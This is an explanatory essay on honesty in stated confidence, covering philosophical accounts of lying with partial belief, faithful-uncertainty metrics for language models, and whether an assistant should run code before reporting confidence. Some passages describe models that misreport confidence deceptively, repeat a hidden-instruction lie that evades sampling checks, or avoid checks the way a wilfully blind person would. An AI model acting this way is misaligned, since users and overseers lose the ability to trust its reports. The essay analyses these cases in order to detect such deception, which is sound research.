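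Researchers applying this test to mathematics would have to track the same candidate answer throughout. If they instead tracked whichever answer the model currently gave the highest probability, confidence would rise even for an ideal reasoner, as in the first table.

| What to look at | Justified rise | Self-reinforcing rise |
|---|---|---|
| The step before the rise | A check that a wrong answer would often fail | A restatement, or a step that assumes the answer |
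| What happens when a check fails | Confidence falls | Confidence stays the same or keeps rising |
| Answers given at the new confidence, over many problems | Right about that often | Right less often |
| Change in confidence in a fixed candidate | Not predictable from the starting number | Favoured candidates tend to gain |

A researcher with an answer key could also insert a wrong candidate answer into a trace and let the model continue. If the model checks the candidate properly, its confidence should usually fall. If confidence rises about as much for inserted wrong answers as for right ones, the later text is raising confidence without providing evidence that the answer is correct.

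Mei and colleagues gave traces to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws before judging the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Someone with a single solution to a mathematics problem may do better to look for a particular check in the trace and repeat it. In the flu example, the model tested 13 and 14 against its own equation, so even a fit would not have shown that the equation was right. Counting the infections round by round would have exposed the mistake.

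## Judging whether a single stated confidence is honest

A model that reports 93 per cent confidence in a wrong answer may have reasoned badly, but the report is dishonest only if the model's actual confidence was different. A speaker can be dishonest about a single question because sincerity depends on whether that one report matches the speaker's own confidence, whereas calibration is a property of a set of answers.

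Suppose the quiz player has credence 0.9 that Canberra is the capital of Australia and 0.3 that Ankara is the capital of Turkey. She tells her teammate that she is 60 per cent sure of each, which is the average of the two. If her credences are well calibrated and she does the same with a hundred such pairs, about 90 of the claims she holds at 0.9 and 30 of those she holds at 0.3 will be true, or 120 out of 200. Her reports are therefore calibrated, even though each differs from her credence by 30 percentage points.

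Other measures do get worse. If she had reported her real credences, her AUROC would have been about 0.81 and her average Brier score 0.15. Because she said 60 per cent for every claim, they are 0.5 and 0.24. But a player who really was 60 per cent sure of all 200 claims would have the same record, so we can't tell from the record whether she hid what she knew or didn't know it.

Sixty per cent would have been a fair summary of the two claims if she had said, "I expect 60 per cent of these to be true." But she gave the number for Canberra, and her teammate will use it to decide whether to submit Canberra. Few people can tell a credence of 0.90 from one of 0.88, so a report that is two points off need not be insincere. But 30 points is well outside any reasonable margin for rounding, and it would be even if she never answered another question.

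*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone may hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith, so a sincere report can still be badly calibrated.

### Lying about something one partly believes

Philosophers who define lying have mostly considered flat statements such as "Canberra is the capital". On the traditional definition, a speaker lies only if she asserts something she believes is false. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili asks how this applies to partial belief. In his example, a politician tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If the politician is 75 per cent confident that it does, he has overstated his confidence but has not lied. If he is 75 per cent confident that it does not, Marsili thinks he is lying, although he doesn't fully believe that his statement is false.

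The philosopher Thomas Carson proposed two wider definitions of lying. One requires the speaker to believe that her statement is false or probably false. This seems to exclude a politician who is only 60 per cent confident that his statement is false. The other requires only that the speaker does not believe her statement to be true. This includes people who have no idea whether they are right and do not care, though philosophers usually accuse them of bullshit rather than lying. Marsili's condition falls between the two and requires a liar to be more confident that her statement is false than that it is true.

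Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, thinks a definition of lying should explain why liars deserve blame. In his view, they deserve it because they expect anyone who trusts them to end up with less accurate credences. He therefore proposes that a speaker lies only if she expects her statement to make a trusting listener's credences less accurate. She judges accuracy by her own credence because, as the Brier derivation showed, she expects any other number to score worse.

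Krauss's main example is a speaker who is 51 per cent confident in a claim and asserts it without qualification to someone who is 50 per cent confident. She expects him to move to 80 per cent. By her own credence, that move raises his expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.33. Krauss says that she is to blame in the same way as a liar, although she thinks her statement is more likely true than false. Had she been 70 per cent confident, the same move would have brought him closer to her credence and would not have raised his expected loss.

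Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, answers with three cases:

- A speaker is certain of a claim but denies it to someone who, as she knows, is already certain that it is false. She is lying, but she can't make him any less accurate.
- The listener is instead 90 per cent confident that the claim is false, and she expects her denial to make him slightly more so. Krauss's condition now holds, although her denial seems no more of a lie than before.
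- Speaker and listener are both 80 per cent confident in a claim. She asserts it and expects his confidence to rise a little. By her lights this leaves him worse off, although she is trying to tell the truth.

Marsili's condition gives the intuitive answer in all three, as Benton notes. In his reply, *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili argues that a definition should first pick out the statements people ordinarily call lies, and that explaining what is wrong with them is a further task. He thinks people have no clear intuition about the speaker with 51 per cent confidence. He also accommodates Krauss's idea. On his view, every lie breaks a norm of sincerity, and breaks it more severely the surer the speaker is that her statement is false. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and that wrong grows with the risk to the listener. This division seems right, because what the listener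 already believed affects how much damage a statement does but not how sincere the speaker is.

Jung's *Gradual Lies*, a conference paper from July 2026, is the most recent proposal and treats lying as a matter of degree. It defines the degree of a lie as the difference between the degree of the assertion and the degree of the belief. Phrases such as "I think" weaken an assertion, while "I swear" strengthens it. One difficulty is that Jung also says speakers almost never have a credence of 1. If a flat assertion has degree 1, nearly every flat statement is a lie to some small degree, including "It's Canberra" from someone who is 90 per cent sure.

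### Applying these accounts to a number

If the quiz player says "I am 60 per cent sure" when her credence is 0.9, she could be making either a weakened claim that Canberra is the capital or a claim that her own confidence is about 60 per cent. The accounts give different results for each.

| Account | The claim is "Canberra is the capital" | The claim is "my confidence is about 60 per cent" |
|---|---|---|
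| Traditional definition | Not a lie | A lie |
| Marsili | Not a lie, but an understatement | A lie |
| Krauss | Depends on the listener's starting credence | Meets his condition, unless the listener already believed it |
| Jung | A difference of −0.3 | A difference of nearly 1 |

Marsili thinks that people usually use words such as "probably" and "certainly" to adjust the strength of an assertion, not to describe their own state of mind. He argues that if "certainly" meant "I am certain", a speaker who said it with 90 per cent confidence would be sure that she was saying something false, which seems too harsh. But he allows that people sometimes mean such words literally. A number given in answer to "How sure are you?" is much more plausibly read that way. His condition then applies unchanged, and the player is lying because she is sure that her confidence is not 60 per cent. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova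 and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, similarly say that a forecaster who reports a 50 per cent chance of sun when he believes it is 70 lies in the traditional sense.

If the claim is about Canberra, Krauss's condition gives odd results. When she reports 60 per cent instead of her actual credence of 90, a teammate who moves from 50 to 60 gets closer to her credence, so her misreport makes him more accurate. A teammate who drops from 80 to 60 becomes less accurate, and one who was already at 60 is unaffected. She says the same words with the same credence each time, and it is hard to see why her honesty should depend on which teammate is listening.

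When Jung says she is 60 per cent sure of Ankara but her credence is 0.3, the difference has the opposite sign from the Canberra case. If only positive differences count, she lied about Ankara but not about Canberra. If the sign doesn't matter, she lied equally about both. If her claim is about her own confidence, the difference is nearly 1 whether she says 60 or 80, because she firmly asserts something she is sure is false. "I swear I am only 60 per cent sure" shows the problem, since the oath strengthens her commitment to the number but not to Canberra.

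An account of honesty for stated numbers has to consider both how far the number is from the speaker's credence and how firmly she asserts it. A simple version would count a report as sincere if the speaker believes her credence lies within the margin her listener would expect. For "60 per cent", that might be 55 to 65. A larger gap would usually make the report more dishonest, though percentage points are a rough measure. A speaker who says 99 per cent when her credence is 90 per cent is off by only 9 points, but she leads her listener to expect one error in a hundred instead of one in ten.

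People tend to be more forgiving of understatement. Marsili's explanation is that a speaker who says "perhaps" commits herself less. That doesn't excuse the quiz player, who commits herself fully to the number 60. People can also understate in order to deceive. In another of Marsili's examples, Luca wants to steal Pietro's winning lottery ticket, so he gives Pietro a wrong address for claiming the prize. He doesn't expect Pietro to believe it, only to become unsure enough to go and check, leaving the ticket behind.

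### Faithful uncertainty as a standard for machines

For language models, the standard of faithful uncertainty that Yona and colleagues propose also applies to one answer at a time. It compares two numbers. A model's *intrinsic confidence* in an answer is the share of its repeated answers that do not contradict it. The *decisiveness* of a response is the probability that a reader would give the answer, judging only by how the model worded it. In practice, another language model plays the reader. For a response that makes one claim, the score is

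faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

If a model answers "Canberra" 14 times out of 20, its intrinsic confidence is 0.7. Saying "I am 90 per cent sure it is Canberra" then scores 0.8, and saying "I am 70 per cent sure" scores 1. A model that said it was 60 per cent sure both when its intrinsic confidence was 0.9 and when it was 0.3 would score 0.7 each time, even though its reports could be perfectly calibrated.

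To compare models, researchers average this score evenly over all levels of intrinsic confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same average to assess models after training. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but one that always sounds 50 per cent sure would score 0.75 by the same formula. A good average therefore doesn't prove that a model's hedges follow its confidence, and the scores of individual answers are more informative.

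A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is a useful test of the standard. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* when the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all agree and are wrong. If such a model says it is certain that Australia's capital is Sydney, its faithfulness is 1. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can correct. A standard of honesty should score them as faithful, provided that the repetition reflects what the model believes.

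*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examines 81 wrong answers that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had kept when asked to answer again. Asking up to three more times corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. But when given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94 per cent of these questions. This suggests that it doubted answers it had seemed sure of when it repeated them. The evidence is weak, though, because the model also abstained on 62 per cent of the questions it had kept getting right.

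Honesty is harder to judge when a model's confidence signals disagree. Tran tracked four signals through the same conversations: stated confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability that the model called its own answer true, and a probe of its internal activity. As the user kept talking, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy stayed the same or improved, while the token probability often rose. The probability that the model called its answer true barely changed, except when a user talked it out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that the four signals cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) also warns that such signals need not measure a single belief.

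Suppose a model's samples agree 70 per cent of the time, it gives its answer a 50 per cent probability of being true, and it tells the user it is 70 per cent sure. Its report matches its samples but is 20 points higher than its own estimate that the answer is true. Yona and colleagues avoid the problem by defining intrinsic confidence through sampling. This makes the standard measurable, but it doesn't show that a sincere report should match sample agreement. A researcher can't settle this by choosing the best-calibrated signal either, because earlier studies disagree about which one that is, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the result can change with the method of comparison, even for the same answers.

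### Evidence about one question

Checking the answer is especially unhelpful for detecting half-believed lies. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain but announces rain to keep the golf course to himself, he will still be right three times in ten. Trpin and colleagues simulated a player trying to work out a coin's bias while hearing someone's misleading predictions. They found that half-believed lies did more damage in the long run than outright ones, and suggest this is because the player keeps trusting the liar.

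A listener who wants to judge one report therefore needs evidence about the speaker's confidence. With a language model, repeated samples are the easiest kind to collect. If a model expresses certainty about Canberra but answers "Sydney" in 9 of 20 new conversations, its wording is clearly a poor guide to its next answer. Agreement among the samples shows much less. The 15 samples in the definition of a self-consistent error use a temperature of 0.5, which makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. If "Sydney" has a probability of 90 per cent at a temperature of 1 and "Canberra" has the rest, all 15 samples will be "Sydney" about 83 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, compared with only about 21 per cent at a temperature of 1.

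A more basic limitation of sampling is that it can't detect a lie the model repeats in every sample. If a model always obeys a hidden instruction to answer "Sydney" with complete confidence, its intrinsic confidence and its decisiveness are both 1. It then scores as perfectly faithful, even if it would answer "Canberra" without the instruction. The score compares how a model words an answer with how often it gives that answer, so it can't reveal a deception that affects both.

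Choices can reveal what a speaker's words conceal. Suppose the quiz player says she is 60 per cent sure of Canberra and then pays $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if Canberra is right. If she cares only about her expected winnings, her credence must be at least 80 per cent. Her teammate can't be sure that this is all she cares about. Say he thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she was misreporting, and that she would buy the ticket 60 per cent of the time if she was and 5 per cent of the time if she wasn't. Her purchase should raise his suspicion to

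(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 57 per cent.

She may simply enjoy gambling, or she may have remembered something useful after giving her number.

Yamin and colleagues developed a test of this kind for models that makes no assumptions about the model's goals. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition, and in a separate conversation they ask it to choose an action. If the stated probability includes all the model's information about the diagnosis, also knowing the action should not help anyone predict the diagnosis. Suppose a model gives a probability of 60 per cent for each of 200 patients and chooses to treat half of them. If 90 of the 100 it treats have the condition, but only 30 of the 100 it doesn't treat have it, its choices contain information that its stated probabilities left out. As in the earlier example of 0.9 and 0.3, a calibration check would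 miss this, because 60 per cent of the 200 patients do have the condition.

In four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models' choices did contain such extra information, though only a little for the strongest models. The test needs many patients because a single choice can't settle the matter. If a model reports 60 per cent for one patient and treats him, that is reasonable for some balance of harms and benefits. Passing the test doesn't prove sincerity, since a model that chose its numbers and actions at random would also pass.

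When a model's stated confidence does not match its choice, the mismatch may also come from how it made the choice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not necessarily act by working out the probability they would state and then applying the rule in their instructions. Weaker models needed different levels of confidence before acting when equivalent instructions were worded differently. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) finds that, in a game with hidden information, a model's stated belief and its move can disagree even when it gives both at the same moment.

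Stakes can still be informative. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study, models bet fictional coins on their answers. About 99 per cent of the answers backed by 40,000 coins or more were correct, while answers with small bets were correct much less often. But the models had nothing real to gain or lose, so training may have shaped their bets, much as it may have shaped their stated confidence.

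With access to a model's internals, researchers can look for a confidence that exists before the model reports it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments that altered a model's activity at the position just after its answer, before anything in the text indicated that it would be asked for its confidence. The results support the view that the model stores a confidence there and retrieves it later, and that the number it states reflects more than its token probabilities. This is evidence that the stated number can report something inside the model, which must be possible for the number to count as a misreport.

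A probe cannot yet show whether a single stated confidence is honest. Researchers usually train probes on whether answers were correct, so, as Yamin and colleagues note, a probe draws on information from outside the model and is hard to interpret as the model's own belief. The reading from Tran's probe on Qwen2.5-7B rose when the model switched to the right answer, but also when it stuck to a wrong one. If a probe like this reads 90 per cent when the model states 60 per cent, it may be measuring how firmly the model will keep its answer.

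### Other explanations for a misleading number

A speaker may have been sincere even when a listener has good evidence that the number is misleading. Suppose the quiz player's evidence supports 90 per cent confidence in Canberra, but her teammate gets the impression that she is 60 per cent sure.

| Explanation | Her credence | What she takes it to be | What she says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | 90% | 90% | "60 per cent" |
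| Error | 60% | 60% | "60 per cent" |
| Poor self-knowledge | 90% | 60% | "60 per cent" |
| Habit of phrasing | 90% | 90% | "Probably", which he takes to mean 60 per cent |

If she is in error, she has weighed her evidence badly but reports the result truthfully. She may also have stopped thinking too early, but that is a separate question from whether she reported honestly. Poor self-knowledge is harder to tell apart from insincerity, because in both cases she would act as if she were 90 per cent sure. Marsili, replying to Krauss, allows for poor self-knowledge by requiring that a liar *takes herself* to be more confident that her statement is false than that it is true. Read literally, this means that a player who honestly misjudges her own confidence is not lying.

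Training can have a similar effect on models. Yamin and colleagues suggest that further training might lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. Yona and colleagues worry that a model could learn to imitate the style of a careful speaker without using its own confidence, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Such a hedge could be misleading, but it would be insincere only if the model had access to its confidence and misreported it.

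A model might also give a trained phrase a private meaning. If it said "perhaps" whenever it was 90 per cent sure, a user who knew this could correct for it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such meanings in 13 models across 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's sample agreement over sentences containing it, then checked how well this average predicted agreement for other sentences with the same phrase.

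GPT-5's averages were off by 11 percentage points within one set of questions, and the error rose to 26 points when Liu and Cohan applied an average from one set to another. Most models' phrases kept a fairly similar order across sets, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. A single "perhaps" is therefore poor evidence of what a model's confidence was, and so of whether the model misreported it. Kumaran and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by giving each phrase a fixed meaning, such as 60 to 70 per cent for "Likely".

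A researcher could test for insincerity more directly by changing only the speaker's reason to misreport. Suppose a model says it is 90 per cent sure the answer is Canberra, but only 60 per cent sure when the prompt adds that unsure models will get easier work. If it still chooses to answer rather than decline at the same stakes, error and poor self-knowledge are weaker explanations for the drop, since neither should depend on the reward. The researcher would also need to try a prompt of the same length that offers no reward, because the stated confidence of a model like Tran's can fall as a conversation gets longer, even without a reward.

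## Deciding whether to report uncertainty that more computation would remove

A user shows an assistant a short function and a file of customer orders, and asks whether the function will read the file without an error. The assistant looks over the code and says it is 70 per cent sure the function will. The code and the file already determine the answer, and the assistant could use a tool to run the function on the file in a second.

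The user may reasonably ask why the assistant did not run the function. Her complaint could be about its decision not to run it or about its honesty. An assistant that runs the function, sees it succeed and still says "70 per cent" has checked properly but misreported the result. If it skips the run and truthfully reports 70 per cent confidence, it may have made a bad decision, but it has not said anything false.

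### What running the function is worth

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the assistant answers "yes" with a credence of 0.7, its expected score is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2

so it would do better to abstain. If it runs the function first, it will give the right answer whether that is "yes" or "no", which is worth 1 minus the cost of running it. The *value of computation* is the difference between this and the best the assistant could do without computing. Here that is 1 point before the cost, because the alternative is to abstain and score 0.

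The value is smaller when the assistant is already fairly sure. With credence p, answering "yes" is worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is positive only when p is above 75 per cent. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) gives the threshold for a general penalty λ as λ/(1 + λ).

| Credence in "yes" | Best choice without running | Its expected score | Gain if the run always settles the question | Gain if it does so 4 times in 10 |
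|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Abstain | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 70% | Abstain | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | Answer "yes" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 99% | Answer "yes" | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.016 |

If a one-second run lowers the score by 0.01 points, the assistant should run the function unless it is more than 99.75 per cent sure of its answer. The last column covers a tool that often times out before the function finishes. If a time-out gives no clue to the answer, the assistant has the same choice as before. At 70 per cent confidence, it should therefore try the run if the attempt lowers the score by less than 0.4 points.

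Other checks always give a verdict but are sometimes wrong. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure the answer is "yes" and could ask a second model that judges such code correctly 60 per cent of the time. It should be about 93 per cent sure if the second model says "yes" and 86 per cent sure if it says "no". It should answer "yes" either way, so asking the second model would not help it choose an answer.

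As Woodard discusses in *Why Double-Check?*, the statisticians David Blackwell and I. J. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. But the standard theory assumes logical omniscience, so it implies that nobody who had the code, the file and the rules of the programming language would need to run the function. The run has value only if we treat its result as something the assistant has yet to learn, as Hacking and Pettigrew do for unfinished calculations.

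Deciding whether to compute also takes computation, which is part of the difficulty Savage saw in accounting for the effort of thinking. If a function takes one second to run, the assistant can run it without first estimating whether the result is worth the time. It should think longer when running the code might delete files or send emails. It should also consider the user's time, since a run that takes the assistant a second may take the user ten minutes to set up.

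The kind of computation also matters. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes problem solving as a series of choices between committing to an answer, checking it, trying another approach, going back and abstaining. It notes that extra samples may not correct an error they all share. If the assistant misremembers how the programming language handles empty cells, running the code once would probably help more than generating twenty more answers.

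### The case for calling the report honest

The simplest defence of the assistant is that it really is 70 per cent confident when it says so. This meets the standard of faithful uncertainty, which, as Yona and colleagues point out, does not require a model to distinguish its true answers from its false ones. It would be absurd to require honest speakers to first remove any doubt they could remove. A mathematician could not honestly give a credence in a theorem that she might prove with another year's work, and the quiz player could not honestly report uncertainty whenever there was an atlas in the next room.

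In the model Halpern, Moses and Vardi present in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, an agent *implicitly* knows a claim if it is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. The assistant has the code and the file. If it also has the rules of the language, only one result is possible, so it implicitly knows whether the function will succeed.

*Algorithmic* knowledge requires more, because the agent knows a claim algorithmically only if it has a procedure that takes the claim and the agent's data and returns "Yes". The procedure can also return "No", meaning that the agent doesn't know the claim to be true, or "?", meaning that the agent can't work out whether it knows. Halpern and colleagues give the example of an expert and a novice at blackjack, who may have seen the same cards but use very different procedures to draw conclusions from them.

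In this model, a procedure must finish within one *round*, the basic unit of activity, and longer calculations continue in later rounds. Before the run, the assistant's procedure returns "?". One round later, it could return "Yes" or a definite "No". Under this model, "70 per cent" is a more detailed "?" and is accurate for the round in which the assistant says it.

But an assistant that can't run code could give the same "?". A user would want to know whether hers can, because only an assistant that can run code would be able to settle the question a second later.

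### The case for calling it misleading

The philosopher Paul Grice discussed a similar problem in a lecture published in 1975. A woman planning a holiday asks a man where a friend lives, and he answers, "Somewhere in the South of France". She will assume that he doesn't know the town, because otherwise he would have named it. If he does know, his answer is true but misleads her.

If an assistant says it is 70 per cent confident that a function works, a user who knows it can run code may think that it ran the function and still had doubts, or that something prevented it from doing so. Either way, she will assume that 70 per cent is the best estimate she can get, and she might spend an afternoon rewriting code that a one-second run would have shown to work.

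A high number can also mislead the user into skipping a check that she would have made if she had known that nobody had run the function. Woodard observes that people usually say they know something to justify not looking into it further, and "I am 99 per cent sure" can have the same effect.

Whether a statement misleads can depend on who is listening, although whether it is sincere does not. A user who knows that the assistant has no tools would not assume that it had run anything, but the same sentence would mislead a user who did assume that. Even if the assistant isn't responsible for everything its users assume, when it has reason to expect the wrong inference, it can prevent it by adding "I have not run it", and it is hard to think of a good reason to leave that out.

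### The case for blaming the assistant anyway

Someone might think that "70 per cent, and I have not run it" is completely honest and still object to it. W. K. Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who suspects his old ship needs repairs but talks himself out of his doubts. He sends it to sea full of emigrants, sincerely believing it is safe. Clifford holds him responsible for their deaths when it sinks, and says he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

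The assistant is different because it keeps its doubt and tells the user about it. The American law of wilful blindness may be a closer comparison. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that a person believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The law can then treat her as if she had known, even if she admits she suspected it.

If a model learned in training to skip any run that was likely to fail, because failures lead to more work, its behaviour would resemble wilful blindness. The assistant in our example is a weaker case, since it assigns only a 30 per cent probability to the function failing and may have skipped the run for no particular reason.

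*Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* considers a principle that does not depend on motive. If someone has evidence about a claim and then gets strong enough evidence that she may have misjudged it, she ought to double-check the claim. An assistant would be in this position if it said that each of its last three functions would probably work and the user reported that all three failed.

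The model of algorithmic knowledge provides another argument for blame. Halpern and colleagues call a procedure *sound* if it never returns a wrong "Yes" or "No", and they point out that a procedure that always returns "?" is sound. They connect soundness with rationality, and expertise with returning "?" less often. An assistant that never ran anything and sincerely reported middling confidence in every answer would likewise never misreport its state, but it would be of very little use. Users therefore need to judge it by something besides honesty.

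Still, skipping a check is often not a fault. A programmer who leaves a prototype untested because nobody will ever use it is not avoiding an unwelcome truth. Whether the assistant should have run the function depends on how useful the result was to the user and how much time and computation the run would have taken. In the scoring example, skipping the run loses her 0.99 points, so the assistant has clearly failed to help her. A truthful report makes that failure less serious, because she can still run the function herself, but it doesn't make skipping the run a good decision.

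### How much checking is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to check something you already know. In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) thinks it often does. Even if your doctors know they have to amputate your right arm, you would want them to look at your chart first. But Friedman also describes someone who looks at the stove dial before leaving for work, goes back and looks again, feels the burner, phones a neighbour, and sends a friend.

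Repeatedly checking an answer that is already well supported wastes time. Friedman argues that it can also be a mistake in reasoning, even if each check adds evidence. On her view, anyone who is really inquiring into a question has suspended judgment about it. But evidence can become too strong for suspending judgment to be reasonable. For example, someone having lunch with her mother can't reasonably be undecided about where her mother is. Once the evidence is that strong, genuinely checking again would require suspending judgment without justification.

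Woodard denies that inquiry requires suspending judgment. For example, a student in an exam solves an equation and comes to know that x = 15, then checks by substituting 15 back in. The student may want to be more confident, although the answer was never in doubt. Someone else might check so that she is less likely to lose her confidence later, or to guard against a different kind of error. Biologists who have seen a structure under a light microscope, for instance, may look for it with an electron microscope, which depends on different physical processes.

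Neither philosopher gives a reason not to run the function at 70 per cent confidence, when the question is still open. Their disagreement matters more after a successful run. Friedman suggests that repeating the same test soon becomes pointless, and a second run on the same file would probably reveal nothing. Woodard's reasons would support a different check, such as counting the orders, because a function can finish without an error and still skip some rows.

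A further question is whether someone who already knows the answer must ever check it. The philosopher Jessica Brown gives the example of a surgeon who knows that she has to remove the left kidney but must still consult the notes. *Inquiry* treats such cases as one of the most serious objections to theories on which a person's interests help determine what she knows. Woodard doesn't commit herself to a requirement to check, and she allows that the surgeon's duty may come from her job rather than from any rule about knowledge.

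This last suggestion fits the assistant well. A colleague who glances at the code can say "70 per cent" and leave it there, but a reviewer with the same credence should run the code if her job is to approve it.

### What developers tell their models to do

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should admit uncertainty where it is relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. An assistant can meet this standard by reporting only "70 per cent". But the constitution also describes how a good professional behaves, which includes working carefully when nobody will check and being honest about what one has and has not done. Honesty about what was done supports adding "not run" to the estimate, and working carefully is a reason to run the function.

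OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks the possible results of answering under uncertainty from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is a reason to run a check that takes little computation, since the check can turn a hedged answer into a confident right one. But the ranking doesn't measure how much better each result is than the next, so a model cannot use it to work out how much computation an improvement justifies.

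### What models do when mistakes are expensive

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether models take the consequences of mistakes into account. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1 per cent of the time and got more than 10 per cent of the answers wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10 per cent of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while a model that always abstains scores 0.

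Overconfidence could explain part of this. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than about 99 per cent sure, so a model that was 99.5 per cent sure of everything would be following its instructions correctly by always answering. However, the researchers report that models sometimes recognised their uncertainty while reasoning and answered anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models trained to reason did no better, and some were among the least responsive to the penalty. The format of the test may also matter, because GPT-4o declined more than half of Kumaran and colleagues' questions when the multiple-choice options included declining.

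Mohamadi and colleagues then used the same kind of scoring in training, a method they call *reinforced hesitation*. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with different penalties and tested them on 2,538 difficult mathematics problems. The last column below shows the scores of three of these versions under the 3-point penalty from the earlier example.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
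|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost never | 0.54 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.69 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.55 |

A small penalty removed almost half the errors and hardly reduced the number of right answers. The largest penalty removed three quarters of the errors, but the model lost about three right answers for every wrong one it avoided. When scored at 3 points per error, this model did little better than the one that had learned never to abstain. A user would therefore want a model whose training penalty roughly matched how bad an error would be for her. The researchers also trained a single model to adjust to the penalty given in the prompt, but it adjusted only weakly.

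On logic puzzles, the penalties changed an even smaller model in much the same way. With a training penalty of 10, it at one stage abstained on 97 per cent of the easier puzzles. It later went back to answering about 90 per cent of them, while still abstaining on nearly all the hard ones. This suggests it had learned to tell easier puzzles from hard ones, rather than just becoming less willing to answer. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

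Abstentions can also help identify where more computation is worthwhile. In one experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues sent each mathematics problem to the most cautious version of the model first, and to a less cautious one only if the first abstained. This got 90 per cent right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, close to the result of taking the most common of 16 answers. On the logic puzzles, asking one model again whenever it abstained raised its share of right answers from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent.

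These models could only try again, not look anything up or run code. Models with search tools often have the opposite problem, and Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents used their tools far more than they needed to. The researchers suggest that a model should search when its own confidence is low, and that without a sense of its uncertainty it will search too much or too little. They also cite evidence that extended reasoning can make models hallucinate more and abstain less often when they should.

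### Three ways to say 70 per cent

Running the function once settles whether it can read one file. But suppose the user wants to know whether it will work on every file her shops will ever send. The assistant might give her any of three reports.

| Report | Ten further passes on ordinary files | What the user should do next |
|---|---|---|
| "70 per cent" | Might change the number a lot or hardly at all | Ask what the assistant has tried |
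| "70 per cent, not run" | Would raise it to 99.96%, if a faulty version would fail on half of such files | Have the assistant run it |
| "70 per cent after ten passed tests" | Would raise it to only 70.2%, if a faulty version would fail on one such file in 1,000 | Look for a different kind of check |

Someone who is still only 70 per cent sure after ten passes probably has a particular worry that ordinary files would seldom test. If she thought the only possible faults were ones that half of all files would reveal, she must have started with a credence of about 0.2 per cent. So the user should ask what the worry is. It might be about files with no orders, which the assistant could test at once, or about a future change in the shops' software, which no test today could settle.

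"Not run" is the most useful label when the assistant has a good reason not to run the function. If it says, "I am 70 per cent sure this will work. I have not run it, because that would email 2,000 customers", the user knows why the doubt remains and can decide whether to set up a safe copy for testing. If running the function would take a second and harm nobody, the assistant should run it before answering.
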